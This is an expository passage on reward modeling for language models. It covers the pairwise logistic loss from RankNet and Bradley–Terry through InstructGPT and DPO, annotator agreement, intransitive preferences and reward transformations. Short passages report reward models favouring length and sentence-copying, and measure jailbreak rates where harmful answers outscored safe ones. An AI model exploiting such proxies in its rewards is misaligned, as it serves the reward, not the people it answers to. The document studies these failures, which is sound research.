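| Scoring function | A language model that outputs one number |

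A language model normally ends with a layer that turns an internal vector into a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, replaced this layer with one that outputs a single number. They used the resulting reward model to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The new layer computes a weighted sum of features, like the linear scoring function in Ranking SVM, but the language model computes these features from the text, so nobody has to design them.

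Let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x. If an annotator preferred response y₁ to response y₂, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function. Writing d for the score difference gives −log σ(d) = log(1 + exp(−d)), which is the pairwise logistic loss. It is exactly RankNet's loss with a target of 1. For example, rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 give a score difference of 0.8, so the model's probability for the recorded choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37.

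As in RankNet, only the difference between the two scores affects the loss. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift the reward model's output before using it, so that answers written by annotators had an average reward of zero.

### Where the loss came from

RankNet used this loss 12 years before the first of OpenAI's reward-model papers. The reference lists in OpenAI's papers indicate fairly clearly whether the loss came from RankNet.

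In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between short video clips. They wrote that their loss follows the Bradley–Terry model and linked it to a choice rule from the psychologists R. Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. They also compared rewards to Elo ratings, which predict the result of a chess game from the difference between the players' ratings. They cited no work on ranking search results.

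*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) brought the method to language models. It cites Christiano and colleagues for the method, but none of the older statistical work. Unlike the others in the series, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) states that its approach to reward modeling "was developed in prior work on learning to rank". It cites Liu's textbook on ranking, Joachims's 2002 paper on clicks and the 2005 eye-tracking study.

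| Work | Cites Bradley–Terry, Luce or Elo | Cites search ranking | Cites earlier papers in this table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | all three | no | – |
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | no | no | Christiano |
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | no | yes, but not RankNet | Christiano, Ziegler |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | no | no | all three |

The statement by Stiennon and colleagues shows that they knew the ranking literature and saw their method as part of it, but it came three years after Christiano and colleagues had taken the loss from Bradley and Terry. Paul Christiano was an author of all four papers, and the loss for pairs of summaries is Ziegler and colleagues' loss with two options instead of four. The documented line therefore runs from Bradley–Terry through Christiano and colleagues to InstructGPT. RankNet has the same statistical source, but none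 of the four papers cites RankNet, though it may still have influenced them.

Unlike Burges and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues also accepted the Bradley–Terry assumption that the items being compared have underlying strengths. They treated the reward as a hidden quantity that explains people's choices.

### From video clips to ranked responses

In the 2017 work, contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each. They chose the better one, called them equal or marked them as impossible to compare. A tie became a target of 0.5, as in RankNet, and the researchers dropped the incomparable pairs. The reward for a clip was the sum of the rewards for its individual steps. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as when they trained on the true reward. For the Atari games, contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results were more mixed.

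Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which is never below 0.05, so the loss on one pair never exceeds log 20, or about 3. This has much the same effect as the bounded losses for wrong labels discussed earlier. At a score difference of −10, the gradient of the ordinary logistic loss with respect to that difference has a magnitude of almost 1, while the corrected loss has a gradient of magnitude less than 0.001. The three later papers omit this correction from their losses.

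The same researchers compared learning from pairs with learning from scores. They trained one model to predict the true total reward for each clip, using squared error, and another only on simulated choices between clips. On the robot tasks, the model that learned from choices did much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

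Ziegler and colleagues had annotators pick the best of four responses, because someone who has already read a long prompt can judge extra responses cheaply. The loss was

loss = −log(exp(r(chosen)) / the sum of exp(r) over the four responses),

the softmax that ListNet uses for the item in first place. The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good annotators used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the language model's writing changed.

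Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000 choices were enough to train a model to continue a story in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. People preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for the first style and 86% for the second. The researchers collected 60,000 choices for summaries, and the model learned mostly to copy whole sentences. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers did not consider this a success, because they suspected that some annotators were checking for copying as a quick way to make sure that a summary was accurate.

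Stiennon and colleagues put more work into the judgments. They trained annotators and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They also collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to check than in the earlier system, which needed labels continuously during training. Annotators made 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of a Reddit post. They recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the loss used only which summary they preferred. Low-confidence comparisons improved the reward model less than the others, but leaving them out still made it worse.

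For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, so each prompt produced 6 to 36 pairs. The training set had 33,207 prompts, which gives about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, less any ties.

At first, Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. When a prompt has nine responses, each appears in eight pairs, so the model was updated on the same text up to eight times. They solved this by using all the pairs from a prompt in the same update. This also takes much less compute, since nine responses need only nine runs of the model even though they form 36 pairs. Burges had sped up RankNet in a similar way. Ouyang and colleagues also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine responses has no more weight than one with four. Ranking SVM needed the same adjustment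 for queries with many pages.

### Accuracy and agreement

Annotators often disagree, so a reward model can't match every choice. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the unseen group's choices and 72.4% of the choices made by the groups they had trained on. Two annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

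Stiennon and colleagues' annotators agreed at a similar rate, 72%. The researchers trained their reward models only on Reddit posts but also tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, matched annotators' choices 66.5% of the time, while annotators matched one another 66.9% of the time.

These results are good, but a model that equals the agreement rate between two people hasn't necessarily reached the highest possible accuracy. Suppose every pair is equally hard and each annotator picks the better response with probability 0.836. Two annotators then agree 72.6% of the time, but a model that always picks the better response matches a single annotator's choice 83.6% of the time. If annotators instead always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the limit falls to 72.6%. The true limit for InstructGPT's data lies between these two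 figures, but we can't work it out from the agreement rate alone.

In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of training comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The researchers also had people make small improvements to summaries. The larger reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model chose the improved version only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people, so it had learned to favour length.

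### Other losses

The basic loss ignores how strongly an annotator prefers a response. A margin loss uses this information by subtracting a margin m from the score difference:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(d − m))),

where m is larger for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, a score difference of 1 gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. The developer has to decide how large a margin "much better" deserves, and σ(d) no longer estimates the chance that an annotator prefers the response.

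When annotators rank several responses, the developer can also use the Plackett–Luce loss on the whole ranking instead of the Bradley–Terry loss on each pair. If people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, each pair within a ranking follows Bradley–Terry, so both losses lead to the same rewards with unlimited data. They can still differ on real data, because the pairwise loss treats the 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses as independent evidence.

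In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested eight losses on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 language model. They trained on about 80,000 pairs and measured how often the preferred response got the higher reward on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. The table shows results for six of the losses. The average also covers hard chat questions and reasoning.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Safety |
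|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| Pairwise logistic with temperature | 93.7% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Focal | 93.6% | 94.3% | 92.0% |
| Hinge | 93.3% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Squared error with a margin | 92.3% | 90.2% | 93.3% |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6% | 74.9% | 94.0% |

The focal loss multiplies the logistic loss by (1 − P)^γ, which concentrates training on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or by a small margin. With γ = 2, a tied pair has about 96 times the loss of a correctly ranked pair with a score difference of 2, compared with 5.5 times under the ordinary logistic loss.

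Liu and colleagues concluded that the pairwise logistic loss is the best overall, but its lead over the next three losses is too small to be meaningful. The temperature version divides the score difference by a constant. A reward model can cancel this by multiplying all its rewards by the same constant, so the two versions can learn the same rankings. Their chat scores still differ by 1.5 points, which suggests that training details can affect the results more than the choice among these four losses does.

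The two losses at the bottom have clearer faults. Squared error with a margin, (d − m)², penalizes a pair when the preferred response scores too far above the rejected one. With a margin of 1, a score difference of 3 gets the same penalty as a difference of −1. The pointwise loss treats every preferred response as good and every rejected one as bad, without comparing them. A rejected answer to an easy question may be better than the preferred answer to a hard one, which probably explains the low chat score. In the safety data, refusing a harmful request is right whatever the alternative, and the pointwise loss did best of all there. This comparison of losses is stronger evidence for training on pairs than RankNet's original search test, because only the loss changed. However, the data were collected as pairs or turned into pairs before training, which favours a pairwise loss.

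The choice of data mattered more than the choice among the better losses. The same model averaged 88.1% after training on a widely used collection of 700,000 pairs and 93.8% after training on the selected 80,000. About 5,000 of the prompts in the smaller set overlapped with the benchmark, but removing them and retraining raised the average to 94.3%.

### Direct preference optimization

Developers usually put a reward model to work through reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the language model gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) the probability before this stage of training. Ziegler and colleagues maximized the average of

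r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

The second term, weighted by β, keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores become less reliable on text unlike its training data.

This approach needs a good reward model, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that training one is difficult and that a poor one can greatly affect the result. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation:

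1. For a given reward, the best language model is π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Ziegler and colleagues had already used this formula to estimate how close their training came to the optimum.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
3. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels in the score difference:

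d = β log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)).

4. The loss is log(1 + exp(−d)), as before.

Suppose only two responses are possible, the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the formula in the first step changes the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.35. The score difference in the third step is then 0.5 × log(0.65/0.2) − 0.5 × log(0.35/0.8) = 1, which is the original difference in reward. The language model's probabilities can therefore serve as the scoring function.

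The third step is essential because it removes Z(x), a sum over every possible response that nobody could compute. Z(x) cancels only because the loss depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards. A pointwise loss on the reward would still contain Z(x).

The derivation proves that the two methods have the same ideal solution, but their results may differ in practice. DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset, while a reward model can score new responses as the language model writes them. In the original tests, DPO performed as well as or better than existing methods based on reinforcement learning, with almost no tuning of settings. *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how well the method handles unfamiliar inputs compared with an explicit reward model. The score from the second step can also be used to rank responses, but Liu and colleagues report that such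 scores are generally less accurate than those of models trained to give rewards.

### Current use

Preference pairs are now used in only part of a language model's training after pretraining. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides this training into three methods. The first teaches the model to follow instructions by imitating examples. The second uses preferences, through reward models or methods such as DPO, and mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to define. The third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks where a program can check the result, such as math problems with known answers.

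Much of the training for reasoning now uses checkable rewards, which come from a program that runs a test and don't require annotators or a learned score. Lambert traces the change through three published recipes: InstructGPT relied on a reward model, Tülu 3 added checkable rewards, and DeepSeek R1 used them on a much larger scale. Developers still use preferences for qualities that have no such test, such as whether an apology sounds sincere.

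The other alternative is a generative reward model, which writes an assessment of a response or says which of two is better, so a developer can read its reasons. In 2024, Liu and colleagues described these models as often less accurate than reward models that output a number. The gap was already small at the top of RewardBench, where the best generative model scored 92.7% and theirs scored 93.8%, although the general-purpose GPT-4o scored only 86.7%. Lambert's 2026 book still presents the Bradley–Terry reward model first, but it also covers generative reward models and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to judge responses to a particular prompt.

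Models now also do much of the labelling that human annotators used to do. People labelled only about 17% of the roughly 82,000 pairs in the Skywork data, and GPT-4 labelled another 10%. For the remaining 73%, an existing reward model scored five responses to each prompt, and the developers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Most of the new reward model's training pairs were therefore derived from another model's absolute scores.

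## Checking what the loss assumes about the people who judge

Minimizing the pairwise logistic loss fits a Bradley–Terry model, so a reward model trained this way depends on that model's assumptions about how people choose. Web rankers depended on the same assumptions, but they caused fewer problems there.

| Assumption | Why web search could tolerate it | What differs for free-form text |
|---|---|---|
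| One number per item explains every choice | Assessors judged one quality, relevance to the query | Responses vary in accuracy, tone, safety and more |
| Preferences don't run in circles | Pairs made from one set of grades can't form a circle | People compare responses directly, and developers pool their choices |
| Errors follow one logistic curve | The search engine used only the order of the scores | Reinforcement learning also uses the size of score differences |
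| All judges share one scale | Written definitions set each grade | No definition settles which tone or level of detail is best |
| Choices reflect quality, not presentation | Engineers could measure position bias by moving results | Length and style are part of the response |

### Preferences that form a circle

Suppose three equally large groups judge responses X, Y and Z to the same prompt. From best to worst, the first group ranks them X, Y, Z; the second ranks them Y, Z, X; and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. Each group is consistent, but two-thirds of people prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X.

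*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same majorities to show why no scores can fit. A probability of 2/3 requires a score difference of log 2, or 0.69. The differences X − Y, Y − Z and Z − X would therefore have to add up to 2.08, but they always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that could output the true probabilities. People with no preferences at all would produce the same scores, although here each group has a clear favourite.

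The model's features determine whether this problem affects it. If they can't distinguish X from Z, the model gives both responses the same score, whichever one people prefer. Dong and colleagues proved that richer features reduce the error from treating different responses as the same, but can expose more circles that no score can fit. In their tests on joke ratings and sushi rankings, the error from circles grew with the number of features, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number.

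Many preference datasets can't be used to detect circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops tests for such circles, mainly for comparisons with numerical results such as basketball scores. It proves that the tests can't work unless the data include at least one set of three items in which every pair has been compared. Reward models are often trained on two responses per prompt, which form only one pair.

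### How often circles occur

Even a judge with a consistent ranking produces some circles by accident. If the judge gets each comparison wrong with probability q, independently of the others, three items form a circle with probability q(1 − q). This is about 5% when q is 5%, 16% when q is 20%, and 25% when q is 50%, which is equivalent to tossing a coin.

In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared the importance of different motives. About 60% never violated transitivity, and the average violation rate was 4%, which is low enough that accidental mistakes could explain it. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, criticized an earlier study for measuring circularity without a model of how choices vary. They reanalysed its data with models that let a person's choices vary while the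 underlying preferences stay transitive. These studies concern individuals, so they can't show how often pooling different people's choices creates circles.

Language models used as judges vary more. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two judges on responses from groups of three models.

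| Judge | Circular choices | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most circles when the three models were similar in quality, as would be expected if the circles came from accidental mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that position bias explained only part of the problem. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts, no circles remained among 20 models.

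Newer models may have fewer circular preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied 20 models' own preferences and found fewer circles in more capable models, although strong position bias in some models contributed to the trend. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that one model's choices can mix several consistent rankings. If so, the model's circles would arise in the same way as those from the three groups of people.

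### One score and one curve

A single score can fail even without circles. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes covering 129 language models. They added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (s(i) − s(j)))).

Bradley–Terry assumes that k is 1 for every pair. With k fixed at 1 for unrelated models, its estimated value was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. The explanation from choice theory is that people compare similar options on the few details that differ, so a small advantage decides more votes.

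A k of 1.37 has a modest effect on predictions, changing a predicted win rate of 55% to only 57%. Bakshi and colleagues treat a similar effect in reward models as a hypothesis, because Arena scores cover many prompts while a reward model scores one response to one prompt. The effect could matter in reward models because their training pairs often contain two responses from the same language model.

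Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives another reason why the curve may vary. Votes can split evenly because two answers are equally good, or because people miss an important difference, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in quality. More votes of the same kind only measure the even split more precisely.

### What pooling does when groups disagree

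*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that if people compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their average chance of beating the others. This order matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

In the next example, 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

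| Response | Wins against the other two | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (B), 60% (C) | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% (A), 100% (C) | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% (A), 0% (B) | 20% | −1.24 |

The pooled fit puts B first, although 60% of people rank A first. Without C, which is nobody's first choice, A would win. B may still be a good compromise, because everyone ranks it first or second. But a developer who uses the logistic loss adopts this voting rule without deciding to.

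Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often.

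Suppose reading about the grant leaves 80% of users 1 point worse off and the other 20% 20 points better off. The average gain is 3.2 points, but answers that mention the grant win only 20% of comparisons. The data don't record how much each person gains or loses, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone. Ratings could record these amounts, but only if people used the same scale. Search engines also serve users who want different things, but they can list several pages, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer.

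Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and calculates the probability that A beats B as

Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. In both, a wide distribution warns the developer that hidden context may affect a response.

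They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The jailbreak rate below is the share of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers for which the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious version uses the 1st percentile of each score distribution.

| Model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
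|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Compared with the single-score model trained on both labels, the cautious model almost halved the jailbreak rate but was two points less accurate on helpfulness. However, the hidden context in this test came from two sets of instructions, which is simpler than disagreement across a whole population. The test also measured only scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

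A developer could instead train a separate model for each group or person, but anonymous pairs don't identify the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. For example, if half the people rank three responses X, Y, Z and half rank them Z, Y, X, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if the two rankings are Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y. The pair data are identical, even though everyone's second choice is Y in the first case and X in the second. Recording several choices from each person would also help tell these cases apart.

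### Disagreement and noise

Some of the disagreement between annotators is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between them after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so people may be about as inconsistent with themselves as with others. However, the tasks were different, and with only 75 comparisons, the 68.0% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

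Subjective comparisons are harder to judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared labels from people working without language-model tools with labels from a more careful process. The two sets of labels agreed on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones.

Language models label more consistently than human annotators, but using them may hide real differences between people. In *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, much more often than human annotators did. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different groups of annotators disagree widely on individual items, even when the disagreement doesn't show up in small leaderboards.

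*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that Arena voters became harder to satisfy over time. If voters apply a stricter standard equally to both answers, the change cancels in the score difference and needn't affect a Bradley–Terry fit. However, voters called both answers bad in 17.0% of votes and declared a tie in another 18.7%, so keeping only votes with a winner would discard over a third of the data.

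### Length and style

Swapping the order of two responses on an annotator's screen can reveal position bias, as it does with search results, but it can't show whether the annotator prefers a response for its length or formatting. Such a preference can enter a reward model's scores, as it did in the summary reward model that learned to favour length.

Judges' preferences can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly even when they are biased, as Xing points out. If response A has a quality of 1.0 and B has a quality of 0.5, but judges add 0.8 for B's headings and bullet points, B scores 1.3 and wins 57% of comparisons. When each response has a fixed bonus like this, the model learns quality plus bonus, and a test for circular preferences doesn't detect the bias.

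Chatbot Arena's style control adds differences in length and formatting to the fit to estimate their effects separately. But a longer answer may also contain more useful information, so removing the whole effect of length could penalize a real advantage. Jahan and colleagues predicted people's choices from differences in nine measured qualities. Coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights, which suggests content matters as well as presentation.

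Many of their preferences came from online forums and were inferred with a rule much like Joachims's rule for clicks. A comment is preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. This reduces the advantage of being posted first, but doesn't correct for the advantage of a persuasive style.

### Models that can represent circles

A model that reads two responses together can represent a circle, but it needs a separate run for every pair, and the order of the responses can affect its choice. The general preference model in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids both problems by giving each response a vector. In the simplest case, with vectors (a, b) and (c, d), the first response beats the second with log odds of

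ad − bc.

Swapping the responses only changes the sign of the result. If every vector ends in 1, the formula becomes a − c, the score difference used in Bradley–Terry. The model can also fit the three groups exactly by placing X, Y and Z at equal angles around a circle.

On datasets built to contain circles, the model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got 50% to 63% right. It also raised the average RewardBench score from 74.9% to 82.3% with Gemma 2B as the base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with the larger Llama 3.1 8B. The RewardBench gains don't show that circles were the problem, because a single score can also rank the preferred response above the rejected one. The extra dimensions may have made the model easier to train.

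Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of scoring model to train a chatbot. The table shows its win rates against GPT-4-Turbo after three rounds of the same training method. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Scoring model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 42.12% | 40.01% | 2,136 |
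| General preference, 2B | 45.61% | 36.06% | 2,498 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 40.92% | 42.55% | 1,948 |
| General preference, 8B | 41.64% | 39.45% | 2,385 |

The general model produced higher raw win rates but longer answers, and it did worse at both sizes when length was controlled for. A scoring model that can represent cyclic preferences can therefore still reward longer answers.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that with two-dimensional vectors, no response can beat all three members of a circle. Adding dimensions doesn't guarantee that this becomes possible for every circle. They added an ordinary score to the vectors, so that a clearly better response can win every comparison. This improved results on RewardBench 2, by 1.23% with Gemma 2B.

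Nash-based training changes the goal as well as the scoring model. It trains the language model to maximize its win rate against its strongest possible rival. For the three groups, the best model gives X, Y and Z equally often and wins half the time against any rival. A model that always gave X would lose to Z two-thirds of the time.

In the A, B, C example, this method chooses A, because A beats each alternative 60% of the time. Unlike the pooled Bradley–Terry fit, it follows the majority, but it gives 40% of people their last choice. It would still leave out the Pell Grant, since 80% of users prefer answers without it. Huang and colleagues report that their version of Nash-based training reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% and outperformed earlier methods. They changed both the scoring model and the training method, so we can't tell from that result alone how much of the improvement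 came from representing circular preferences.

### The case for a single score

A scoring function takes little compute because it scores each response once. General preference models also need only one run per response, but their output may not give a clear order, so the developer still needs a rule for choosing a winner.

The available measurements also suggest that a single score loses little on average. Xing found that the circular part of Arena votes was larger than chance would explain (p = 0.008), but that ignoring it worsened the fit only slightly. Bakshi and colleagues found that general preference models predicted held-out Arena votes hardly any better than Bradley–Terry. Their own correction for related models barely changed the leaderboard's order.

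Fitting Bradley–Terry scores can even reduce the harm that circular preferences do to a ranking. Many automatic tests compare every language model with one fixed baseline, and Xu and colleagues showed that changing the baseline can change the ranking. Comparing all the models with one another and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

However, both the Arena studies and this ranking test combine results from many prompts. Circular preferences on individual prompts can cancel out when averaged, as they did for GPT-4-Turbo, but a reward model has to score the responses to each prompt separately.

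## Checking what the learned score can be used for

A reward model can put every response in the right order and still be a poor choice for training a language model. A search engine only sorts by its scores, so any increasing transformation, such as cubing, leaves the ranking unchanged. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so the size of each reward also matters.

Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. One language model always writes the second response, for an average reward of 1. Another writes the first and third equally often, for an average of 1.5, so reinforcement learning favours it. Taking the square root of each reward keeps the responses in the same order but changes the averages to 1 and 0.87, so reinforcement learning now favours the first model.

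As in the Pell Grant example, training makes the size of a score difference reflect how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much they gain from it. Nearly everyone may prefer an answer with a typo corrected, though the benefit is tiny.

### The constant that training leaves open

Developers usually pair responses to the same prompt, as search engines pair pages for the same query. With such pairs, adding the same number to every reward for one prompt doesn't change the score differences or the loss. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, write this number as C(x) because it can differ for each prompt x.

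| Prompt | Response | Reward, version 1 | Reward, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | A (preferred) | 2 | 2 |
| Easy question | B | 1 | 1 |
| Hard question | C (preferred) | 0 | 10 |
| Hard question | D | −3 | 7 |

Both versions have score differences of 1 and 3 and a total loss of 0.36, so the preference data gives no reason to choose one over the other. But a developer who keeps every response with a reward above 1.5 would keep only A under version 1, and A, C and D under version 2. Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the rewards.

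| Use of the rewards | Does the constant cancel? |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | Yes, at the optimum |
| GRPO | Yes |
| Updating on one response at a time, with no average subtracted | Only on average |
| Applying one cutoff to all prompts | No |
| Applying a curved transformation, such as a logarithm | No |

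*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that exact training updates depend on each response's reward minus the average reward for the prompt, so the constant cancels. In practice, training estimates these updates from samples. In version 2, an update based only on D makes D more likely, even though D is the worse response. Over many updates, C's larger reward outweighs this effect, so the constant adds noise but doesn't change the goal.

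Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If A and B form one group and C and D another, the rewards become +1 and −1 in both groups and both versions. The division also removes the size of the gap, so a difference that the reward model can barely detect affects training as much as a clear one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) criticizes GRPO for treating unreliable scores like reliable ones.

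The cancellation can also be useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that compared each response with a fixed "anchor" response. The order of the two was the same for every response to a given prompt, so that position bias would cancel within the group.

### When the right order is enough

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Any score that puts the responses in the right order picks the best one, regardless of the gaps between the scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call this property order consistency. They argue that a reward model only has to order responses correctly and doesn't have to estimate Bradley–Terry probabilities, which may be harder.

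Their alternative is to label each preferred response 1 and each rejected response 0, train an ordinary classifier on single responses rather than pairs, and use the classifier's log odds as the reward. Any standard classifier works, including boosted trees.

Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models and two sets of prompts. They trained small neural networks or boosted trees on preferences from an existing reward model, with fixed numerical summaries of the text as input. They then used each learned score to choose the best of 500 responses and evaluated the chosen response with the existing reward model. The classifiers generally did better, although Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' results also worsened less as the share of wrong labels rose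 from about 5% to 38%.

A pointwise loss of this kind came last in the Skywork comparison described earlier. The Skywork developers selected their pairs carefully, so a low error rate might explain part of the difference. They also trained a whole language model and measured accuracy on a benchmark, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Sun and colleagues also tried pairing responses to different prompts. These pairs differ more in quality on average, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. This improved the results, especially when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality. In principle, such pairs could also determine the constants, since a choice between A and C relates the rewards for the two prompts. But the annotator here was a reward model, and if it had learned only from pairs within prompts, its choice would depend on its own arbitrary constants. A human annotator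 would have to decide whether a good answer to an easy question is better than a fair answer to a hard one.

### Transforming rewards before using them

Wang and colleagues argue that raw Bradley–Terry rewards are the wrong quantity to maximize. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the two rewards and σ is the logistic function. They then train on

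transformed reward = log σ(r − r_ref).

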